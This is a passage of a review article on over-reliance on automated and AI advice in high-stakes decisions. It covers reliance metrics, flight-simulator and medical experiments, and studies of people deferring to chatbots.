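# Over-reliance on automated recommendations in high-stakes decisions

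## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on automated recommendations means following a machine's advice when the advice is wrong. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists all study it. It matters most when a person makes the final decision on something serious, such as a doctor diagnosing a patient, a judge setting a prison term or a caseworker deciding on a family's food benefits. The advice may be a score, a label, an alert or a chatbot's answer. Researchers disagree about what usually goes wrong when people decide whether to follow it. Some hold that people defer too readily, others that they reject good advice, and others that which of the two happens depends on how the advice is displayed and on the workplace.

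Suppose a doctor reading a breast scan notices a faint shadow and leans towards calling the patient back. The software rates the scan as low-risk, so the doctor does not call her back, and she has cancer. This is over-reliance, which is following advice that is wrong. If the software had rightly marked the shadow as suspicious and the doctor had dismissed the mark, the error would be under-reliance, which is rejecting or ignoring advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue against simply making people accept as much advice as possible, using a similar case in which a machine's advice leads a physician to miss a cancer they would have found alone.

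Researchers who study cockpits and control rooms sort the errors another way. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a doctor orders a biopsy because the software marked a harmless cyst. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a doctor looks less closely than usual at an unmarked scan and misses a tumour. Omission errors are harder to study because there is no advice to accept or reject.

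Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary information, including one's own correct judgement. It is one cause of over-reliance, but a person can over-rely without it. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if a tool is right more often than a person, and its mistakes follow no pattern the person could detect, the best policy is to always follow it. Someone who does so will sometimes follow wrong advice, which researchers will count as over-reliance even though no one could have judged better. Similarly, one explanation for under-reliance is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice when one would take the same advice from a person, or when the algorithm is more accurate than one's own judgement. But people also reject correct advice for sensible reasons that happen to mislead them in that case.

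### Where the ideas come from

The worry is older than AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' forecasts with simple statistical rules and found the rules at least as good in nearly every study he could gather. This evidence suggested that the problem was getting professionals to use a formula.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who worked on industrial process control, argued that automation can "expand rather than eliminate problems with the human operator". One of her ironies, which *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates, is that a firm automates a job because the machine does it more reliably or more cheaply than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that the machine is working. Human review, in which a person must check or approve a machine's output before it takes effect,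 has the same difficulty.

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for relying on it too little. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues equate these terms with over-reliance and under-reliance in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025). John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that trust should match what the automation can do, so more trust is an improvement only where people had too little. They also distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior, and this distinction matters a good deal for measurement.

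### The standard experiment

Psychologists had long studied how people use advice from other people in the judge-advisor system, where a "judge" gives an answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Studies that put an AI in the advisor's place multiplied from about 2020, according to Ibrahim and colleagues.

The first answer is what makes the results readable, since it shows what the person would have done alone. In a yes/no task, four outcomes are possible when the first answer and the advice differ:

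| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues turn these outcomes into two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of final answers that are right among cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the same share among cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. Someone who scored 100% on both would end with the right answer in every case where only their first answer or only the advice was right.

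The researchers tested the measures on 200 people recruited online, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake and earned 12 cents per correct decision. In the group that saw the software's verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. The researchers concluded that participants were good at resisting wrong advice and that under-reliance was severe. Another reading is that participants mostly kept their initial answers whatever the advice, since they switched to the software's answer in about 30% of the cases where switching would help and about 28% of the cases where it would hurt. Because their initial answers were right slightly more often than the advice (55.5% against 50%), switching at equal rates could only lower their accuracy. It fell to 53.9%, though the change was not statistically significant.

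The software was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that its advice in that experiment was right only half the time. Oversampling errors gives researchers enough of them to study, but people's accuracy on such a sample is a poor guide to their accuracy in ordinary use.

Where the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

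Suppose a caseworker first estimates a household's monthly income at $1,000, sees a tool's estimate of $1,400, and settles on $1,300. The caseworker moved $300 of the $400 toward the tool's estimate, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they split the difference, and 1 means they adopted the advice. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, and it doesn't depend on the correct answer. A weight of 0.75 is serious over-reliance if the household earns $1,000, but if it earns $1,400, the caseworker moved too little.

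The three-step design may make people seem more resistant to advice than they would be at work. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that in many real settings nobody records an independent judgement before the AI's output appears, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Twenty used the multi-step design, twenty recruited lay people or online crowd workers, and seven only simulated the AI. The measures are reasonably sound, but researchers have seldom applied them to professionals making the kinds of decisions they are trained to make.

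### Why agreement and trust are poor measures

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's. It is easy to collect from any agency's records, but misleading. Two judges who each get 90% of yes/no cases right, and who never communicate, will agree 82% of the time if their errors are independent. An auditor who found that a caseworker agreed with a tool in 82% of cases could not tell from that figure whether the tool had influenced any decision. For this reason, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. The switch fraction, the share of such cases in which the person moves to the AI's answer, measures influence but not whether that influence improved the decisions.

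Asking people how much they trust a system has a different weakness, which is that trust doesn't always match behaviour. In an example from Schemmer and colleagues, a client may distrust a bank's adviser and still decide that the advice is the best option on offer. A client who trusts the adviser may also turn down a particular suggestion. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence all affect behaviour without changing trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how far they trusted and relied on the system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendation, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in what people did. A survey that finds high trust or healthy scepticism among staff is therefore weak evidence of whether they over-rely on a system.

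A score called "appropriate reliance" can rise even when people get no better at spotting wrong advice. Many studies calculate it by adding the cases in which people followed right advice to those in which they rejected wrong advice. When most of the advice is right, anything that makes people more compliant raises the total. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the advice raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and by 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that people became better at spotting errors. They overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the explanations' effect on compliance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

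### Relying too often and relying at the wrong moments

The usual definitions can also classify the same people as both under-reliant and over-reliant. When a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, it seems the person should have followed the AI more, which is under-reliance. But when researchers go through such data case by case, they often find that most of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong advice, which is over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) set out to remove this contradiction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

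The solution is to measure separately how often a person follows the AI and whether they do so in the right cases. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right in 70% of cases and a person follows 70% of its advice. If the person chooses at random which advice to follow, they accept correct advice in 49% of cases and reject wrong advice in 9%. They are therefore right in only 58% of cases, even though they follow advice as often as it is correct. Following all of it would have made them right in 70%.

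Guo and colleagues put this on a formal footing. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI, given that the AI's answer and the person's own answer differ. They then compare four scores:

- **The baseline** is what one would earn by always following whichever is better on average, the person or the AI.
- **The benchmark** is what an ideal decision-maker would earn who sees the case and both answers, and knows how likely each answer is to be right.
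- **The constrained benchmark** is what the same ideal decision-maker would earn if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, while still choosing the best occasions.
- **The actual score** is what the real person earned.

The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most the person and the AI could gain by combining what they know. Reliance loss is the drop from the benchmark to the constrained benchmark, divided by that gap. Discrimination loss is the drop from the constrained benchmark to the actual score, divided by the same gap. In an invented example with a baseline of 80, a benchmark of 90, a constrained benchmark of 89 and an actual score of 82, reliance loss is 0.1 and discrimination loss is 0.7. Telling this person to trust the AI a little less would therefore recover very little of the lost score.

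Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as themselves. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations brought no improvement because people over-relied on the AI. In the reanalysis, participants did follow the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their shortfall came from misjudging which questions to accept the AI's answer on. The main calculation lets the ideal decision-maker learn from the same cases it is scored on, which inflates the shortfall, but a coarser calculation that avoids this led to the same conclusions.

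The remedy depends on which mistake a person makes. Someone who misjudges how good a tool is overall may need only its accuracy figure, but someone who knows the figure and still accepts the wrong answers needs help with individual cases. Calibrated confidence might help, meaning that answers the system gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Cognitive forcing might also help. This is a design that makes people think before they see or accept advice, for example by having them record their own answer first.

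Researchers use "over-reliance" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Guo and colleagues and Schoeffer and colleagues use it for following the AI too often across a whole set of cases, whereas the studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis generally apply it to single decisions. Doctors at a hospital could follow the AI no more often than they should overall and still follow wrong advice for many patients.

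### When a reviewer adds accuracy

A short calculation shows what these rates mean for results. Take a yes/no task in which the AI is right with probability p. The person accepts a share a of its right advice and a share b of its wrong advice. The final answer can be right because the AI was right and the person accepted its advice, which has probability p·a. It can also be right because the AI was wrong and the person rejected its advice, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − b), since in a yes/no task rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. So:

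final accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time, and a person accepts 90% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. Out of 1,000 cases, the person corrects 60 of the AI's 150 wrong answers but replaces 85 of its 850 right answers with wrong ones. Final accuracy is 82.5%, lower than the AI's 85%. A reviewer improves accuracy only by correcting more errors than they introduce. This reviewer would match the AI's accuracy by accepting about 43% of the wrong advice instead of 60%, or about 93% of the right advice instead of 90%.

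The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. At an accuracy of 98%, 1,000 cases contain only 20 errors. Even a reviewer who catches all of them lowers accuracy by overturning more than 20 of the 980 right answers, so a, the share of right answers the reviewer accepts, has to exceed about 0.98. Correcting 20 errors and overturning 20 right answers makes 40 reversals, or 4% of all cases. This is consistent with a proof by Schoeffer and colleagues that anyone who follows less than 2p − 1 of the advice of an AI with accuracy p, here 96%, will be less accurate than the AI alone. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors, like the one in the earlier example, corrects eight cases and can overturn at most seven right answers and still improve on the AI.

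Whether 82.5% counts as a success depends on the comparison. If the person working alone would be right 75% of the time, the pair achieves augmentation, which means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. It falls short of synergy, which means that the pair does better than either one alone. Computer scientists often call synergy "complementary performance", and Guo and colleagues cite many experiments in which the pair did worse than the AI by itself. Augmentation is the relevant test for a clinic deciding whether to give its doctors a tool that could never lawfully act without them. An agency deciding whether to add a human check to an existing automated system needs to know whether the pair does better than the system alone, which a finding that staff "perform better with AI" does not show.

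The formula also treats all errors as equal. A missed cancer and a needless second scan each count as one mistake, so a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy could still be worth having if the errors they catch are the serious ones. Guo and colleagues account for this by scoring decisions by their payoffs, but someone has to choose those payoffs.

The standard measures assume a distinct piece of advice and a known right answer. Conversations with large language models (LLMs), the text-producing AI behind chatbots, often have neither. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how the measures fail there. A user may ask a question, refine it and ask again over many turns, so there is no single moment of acceptance. One reply can contain a sound argument and a false claim, and the user may accept either. For advice about a career or a relationship, there is no known right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues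 suggest measuring how much of a chatbot's text users keep in their final version, whether they click through to sources, and how often they catch errors that researchers have planted.

They also propose judging reliance by its outcome, so that over-reliance would mean relying on the chatbot and failing to reach one's goal. But a person who followed sound advice and had bad luck would then count as having over-relied, which is a stronger form of the problem with judging reliance by hindsight. Planting errors in the advice avoids this problem because the researcher knows in advance which advice is wrong.

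## The view that professionals defer too readily to automated advice

Some researchers hold that professionals stop checking a machine's advice once they expect it to be right. If this is common, professionals do not catch the machine's errors, and hospitals and airlines that rely on them to do so have less protection than they think. These researchers can accept that automation improves decisions overall, because their claim concerns the cases where the machine is wrong, which professionals are there to catch.

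### The flight-simulator experiments

The early evidence comes from aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The 80 participants were students, not pilots. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. The researchers gave half of them the computer aid and told this group that it could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

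According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the same experiment, each participant faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Participants with the aid made omission errors, missing an average of 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Participants with the aid also made commission errors, following about 65% of the wrong instructions even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

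The aid still raised overall performance. People with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for people without it. But the aid was right on 88, so the group did about as well as it would have by always obeying it. By Skitka's averages, participants caught between five and six of the aid's 12 failures but responded incorrectly to about five of the 88 events on which it was right, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. They also underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%.

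Professional pilots behaved similarly. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough by itself to diagnose a fire. A 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Employers who ask staff whether they check the machine's output may therefore get sincere but false answers.

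### Whether expertise protects doctors

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for every scan. According to Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the first 10 suggestions were always right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

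| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were better at resisting incorrect suggestions but still got more than half of these cases wrong. The table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done on the same 12 scans without suggestions, so some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them.

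A more recent experiment found a larger effect of training. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Half of the estimates that residents saw were deliberately wrong. Among residents in their first three years, the share of correct management decisions fell from 77.3% with right estimates to 45.3% with wrong ones. When the patient had cancer, it fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did about equally well with right and wrong estimates (90.7% and 89.3%).

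The senior residents doubted the wrong estimates. Their median confidence in them was 1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 for the junior residents. But each group had only 10 people. Every wrong estimate was also off by at least 33 percentage points, so even the senior residents might have missed smaller errors.

STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) summarises a study by Morais, Godbole and colleagues (2026) in *Surgical Endoscopy*. Nineteen surgeons looked at still images from robotic gallbladder operations, on which a mock AI had marked where to cut. They accepted 76.9% of the right suggestions, but also 43 of the 71 wrong ones (60.6%). Overall, they made the correct choice 65.4% of the time. These figures imply that about 69% of the suggestions were right, so the surgeons would have done slightly better by accepting all of them.

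Knowing about AI may not be enough to prevent over-reliance either. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers gave one group error-free answers and inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's answers.

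*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT and that physicians in the group with flawed answers scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the difference combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. Still, it shows that the course had not fully protected the physicians from bad advice. The same researchers have since tested a behavioural nudge to reduce automation bias, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

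### When patients' outcomes contradict the advice

A doctor can also discover that a tool is wrong by seeing what happens to patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, with 105 and 118 participants recruited online, that tested whether physicians do this. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

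The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered either way. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Label | Share of patients given the drug | Rated effectiveness | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | High sensitivity | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
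| Experiment 1 | Low sensitivity | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2 | High sensitivity | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Experiment 2 | Low sensitivity | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

The false label would have harmed real patients. In the first experiment, about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients went without a drug that would have raised their chance of recovery from 20% to 70%, a loss of between six and seven recoveries per physician. In the second, physicians believed that a useless drug worked. The AI label accounts for only part of that mistake, since people often credit a treatment when most patients get better anyway, and the physicians also overrated the drug for patients with the unfavourable label. The label added the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients.

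Following the advice also made it harder to discover that it was wrong. In the first experiment, the physicians treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, so they had only about three untreated patients from whom to judge how often people recovered without the drug. A clinic that always follows a tool's recommendations has the same problem, because it never sees what would have happened otherwise.

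Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring may have been sensible. Nothing in the instructions suggested that the AI was unvalidated, the physicians knew nothing about the disease, and doctors learn to follow tested protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of the first few decisions, but a weaker one of the final ratings, which physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. Participants' opinions of the AI did not explain their behaviour. In the first experiment, those who rated it as more reliable did not follow its labels measurably more.

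### Why trained people defer

One proposed mechanism is anchoring, in which seeing a number pulls a person's own estimate towards it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues measured this in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with a working AI's prediction on the screen. A statistical model of the final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's prediction. The AI's weight was 0.48 on images with a 10-second countdown and 0.41 on those without one.

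Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually a good policy, so giving the AI nearly half the weight isn't a mistake in itself. The experts' average error fell when they had the AI, but they also moved their estimates toward its poor predictions, though less than toward its good ones. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, and those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more.

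Another explanation is that people defer to automated advice to save effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes people's preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. The omission errors in the flight simulator fit this explanation, since students with the aid overlooked gauges that students without it watched closely. But the students with the aid said they had worked just as hard, and they were no better at tracking the target, so any attention they saved did not go into the main task.

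Alberdi et al. (2009) doubt that complacency is the usual cause of omission errors, and argue that these errors often result from complex reasoning under uncertainty. For example, a radiologist who knows that the software marks most tumours has some reason to think that a faint, unmarked shadow is harmless. If the shadow is a tumour, a radiologist who dismissed it for this reason weighed the evidence and reached the wrong conclusion, so telling them to pay more attention would not help much.

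People may also feel less responsible for a task they share with a machine. In the flight simulator, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). But they said this after the flights, so some may have been explaining errors they had already made. Skitka then ran a second experiment with 48 students flying alone and 48 pairs. Pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as individuals did, which suggests that adding another reviewer may not fix the problem.

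The airline pilots who felt personally accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but accountability that the researchers imposed had no significant effect. The registration of Qazi's trial on MedPath also lists diffused responsibility as a possible cause of over-reliance, along with overconfidence in technology and handing over mental work. Comparing how people respond to good and bad advice cannot show which of these causes is responsible.

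Finally, a run of accurate advice may teach people to stop checking. Dratsch and colleagues gave every radiologist 10 correct suggestions before the first wrong one, which resembles how a hospital comes to trust a new tool. The experiment had no group that saw errors from the start, so it cannot show how much the early accuracy mattered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does cite research in which early interactions with a system strongly shaped later behaviour. But deference does not require a good record, since the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues followed labels that had never been informative.

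### Why the rates run from 7% to 60%

Rosbach and colleagues reported an automation bias rate of 7% among pathologists, far below the surgeons' 60.6%, but most of the difference comes from what each team counted. The surgeons' figure is the share of wrong suggestions they accepted. The pathologists' figure is the number of times an expert dropped a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one (38), divided by all 560 assessments made with the AI, including the many in which the AI was right. Dividing the surgeons' 43 acceptances by all the suggestions they saw gives a rate of roughly a fifth. Some of those surgeons might have chosen the wrong place to cut even without the AI, and the pathologists' measure would also exclude those cases.

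A single trial can support very different estimates of how often professionals defer to wrong advice. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses after seeing an AI's prediction, which was wrong in 120 cases. The final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of these, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI.

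| What is counted | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses that matched a wrong prediction, among all wrong predictions | 93 ÷ 120 | 77.5% |
| Correct diagnoses changed to match a wrong prediction, among all wrong predictions | 12 ÷ 120 | 10% |
| Correct diagnoses changed to match a wrong prediction, among all assisted diagnoses | 12 ÷ 5,264 | 0.2% |

The measure Schemmer and colleagues recommend would divide the 12 by the number of cases in which the pathologist was right when working alone and the AI was wrong. There were at most 39 such cases, so the rate is at least 31%. This rate is useful for judging how well pathologists defend a correct judgement, while a hospital estimating how many patients the tool will harm needs the 0.2%.

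Any rate calculated over all cases depends directly on how often the advice is wrong. The AI was wrong in 2% of the lung diagnoses, about 30% of the surgeons' images and half of the residents' cases. In the tumour-cell experiment, the detections were highly accurate for about half of the images and had substantial errors for the rest. In an earlier report of that experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) note that previous medical studies put the rate of overturned correct judgements at 6% to 11%. Those figures would not apply to a tool that was wrong much more or less often.

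Task difficulty matters because people can reject only the errors they notice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes a pathology tool that improved readers' performance overall but misled them on hard cases. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, concludes that individual clinicians often could not reliably tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

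Estimating tumour cells by eye is also hard, and experts differ widely, so the 7% is less certain than it looks. Some experts would have changed their answers after two weeks anyway, and no group repeated the task without the AI to show how many. The experts switched to the AI's side of the clinical cut-off in only 67 of the 560 assessments, so they did not follow it blindly. Of those switches, 38 were wrong and 29 were right. Time pressure didn't change the number of wrong switches, but it made the estimates in those cases less accurate. They were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without time pressure.

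### Whether the experiments exaggerate the problem

Critics object that many of these experiments used simulated tools that erred far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and that participants had no patient to protect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some support for this. It found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In the four that found none, experts did tasks that matched their work, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Five of the nine used online workers to judge matters they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

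With more accurate tools, deferring also does far more good than harm. In the lung trial, pathologists replaced a wrong diagnosis with a right one 477 times and gave up a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one 12 times. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports a similar pattern in 1,300 assessments of ear images. Clinicians accepted 79% of the recommendations that differed from their first diagnosis, and 96% of the resulting diagnoses were right. When they rejected such a recommendation, they were right only 32% of the time. With the AI's support, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Following bad advice cannot explain 33 of those 46, because the AI had agreed with the correct first diagnosis.

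The reply is that a low error rate reduces the number of bad outcomes but doesn't make each error easier to catch, and may even make it harder. In the flight simulator, students who thought the aid was wrong more often were less likely to follow its instructions. If the same holds for doctors, they should be warier in an experiment where 30% of the advice is wrong than when using a tool that fails once in fifty cases, so the experiments would understate the problem. The lung trial had the rare errors that critics ask for, and pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of the 120 cases where the AI was wrong. But they had also been wrong in most of those cases when working alone, so the result is better evidence that the images were hard than that the pathologists deferred to the AI.

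The effect also persists with realistic tools. The tumour-cell experiment tested practising pathology staff with a working AI that made its natural errors. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the patient's clinical background, which may have made participants less careful than at work. The objection about missing stakes therefore applies to that experiment, as it does to every experiment with invented patients or still images.

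Tools that perform badly do reach hospitals, which weakens the objection about frequent errors. Sánchez cites a sepsis-prediction model already in clinical use that scored 0.63 when outside researchers tested it, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A tool can also become less accurate when a hospital uses it on patients unlike those in its training data. The staff would then be much like the participants in these experiments, except that nobody would have told them which advice was wrong.

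## The view that chatbots make people give up their own judgement

Most of the tools in the experiments on doctors and pilots did one job. Software that rates mammograms can't assess a rash, so a doctor who sees a rash still has to work out what she knows about it. An LLM will answer almost any question in fluent prose within seconds. Some researchers think this produces a new kind of error, in which people stop asking whether they know enough to decide. That question matters in a clinic or a benefits office because realising that they don't know leads people to order another test, ask a supervisor or request a missing document.

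Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" for the error of adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over one defined step, such as a sum to a calculator, and keeps control of the reasoning. They consider it broader than automation bias because the person stops deliberating altogether. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the distinction between surrender and offloading to explain why generative AI reduced how much mathematics students retained, when calculators and search engines had not.

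### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) on the same screen. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

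People opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone. It was not measurably lower among those who had received more wrong answers.

The table shows the share of puzzles people solved in this experiment and in a later one that added payment and feedback. The last two columns include puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot.

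| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 79.8% follow rate overstates how much good judgement people gave up. The chatbot's wrong answers were the intuitive ones, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong anyway. In the first experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. If all of that loss came from the 52.8% of puzzles on which people opened the chatbot, they lost about 27 right answers for every 100 wrong answers they saw. That is a large loss, but about a third of the follow rate. Because right and wrong advice were about equally common, people with the chatbot still solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people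 without it.

The word "surrender" also describes a state of mind, which the experiments did not observe. When people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they gave its answer in 73.2% of cases across the three experiments, and Shaw and Nave classified these cases as surrender. Someone who thought hard, settled on 10 cents and then found that the chatbot gave the same answer would also be counted.

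Time pressure lowered accuracy with or without the chatbot. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy on a puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6% without the chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the advice was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Hurried people with good advice did much better than unhurried people without the chatbot. Time pressure did not make people consult the chatbot more often, and there was no reliable evidence that it made them worse at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

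In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right advice. But payment and feedback also made people better at solving puzzles alone. With wrong advice, they scored 19 points below their unaided accuracy, compared with 12 points below in the control group. Each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, so these estimates are imprecise, but they don't suggest that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice. Everyone who received payment also received feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

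Shaw does not think cognitive surrender is always a mistake. In an interview reported by Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, he said it can make reasoning faster and more accurate. He also described the experiments as a clean demonstration "rather than a complete map of AI use in the wild".

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

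Shaw and Nave measured whether people were right, but not whether they would have preferred to give no answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. After the first experiment, they showed participants saved copies of its wrong answers.

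In the second experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3%. Across the groups that had no money at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it. Average confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale with the AI. News reports such as Constantin's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026) present the accuracy and confidence figures together, but they come from different sets of participants. In the experiment that measured confidence, only 17% of answers without the AI were "I don't know", perhaps because being asked to rate their confidence encouraged people to guess.

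The last three experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

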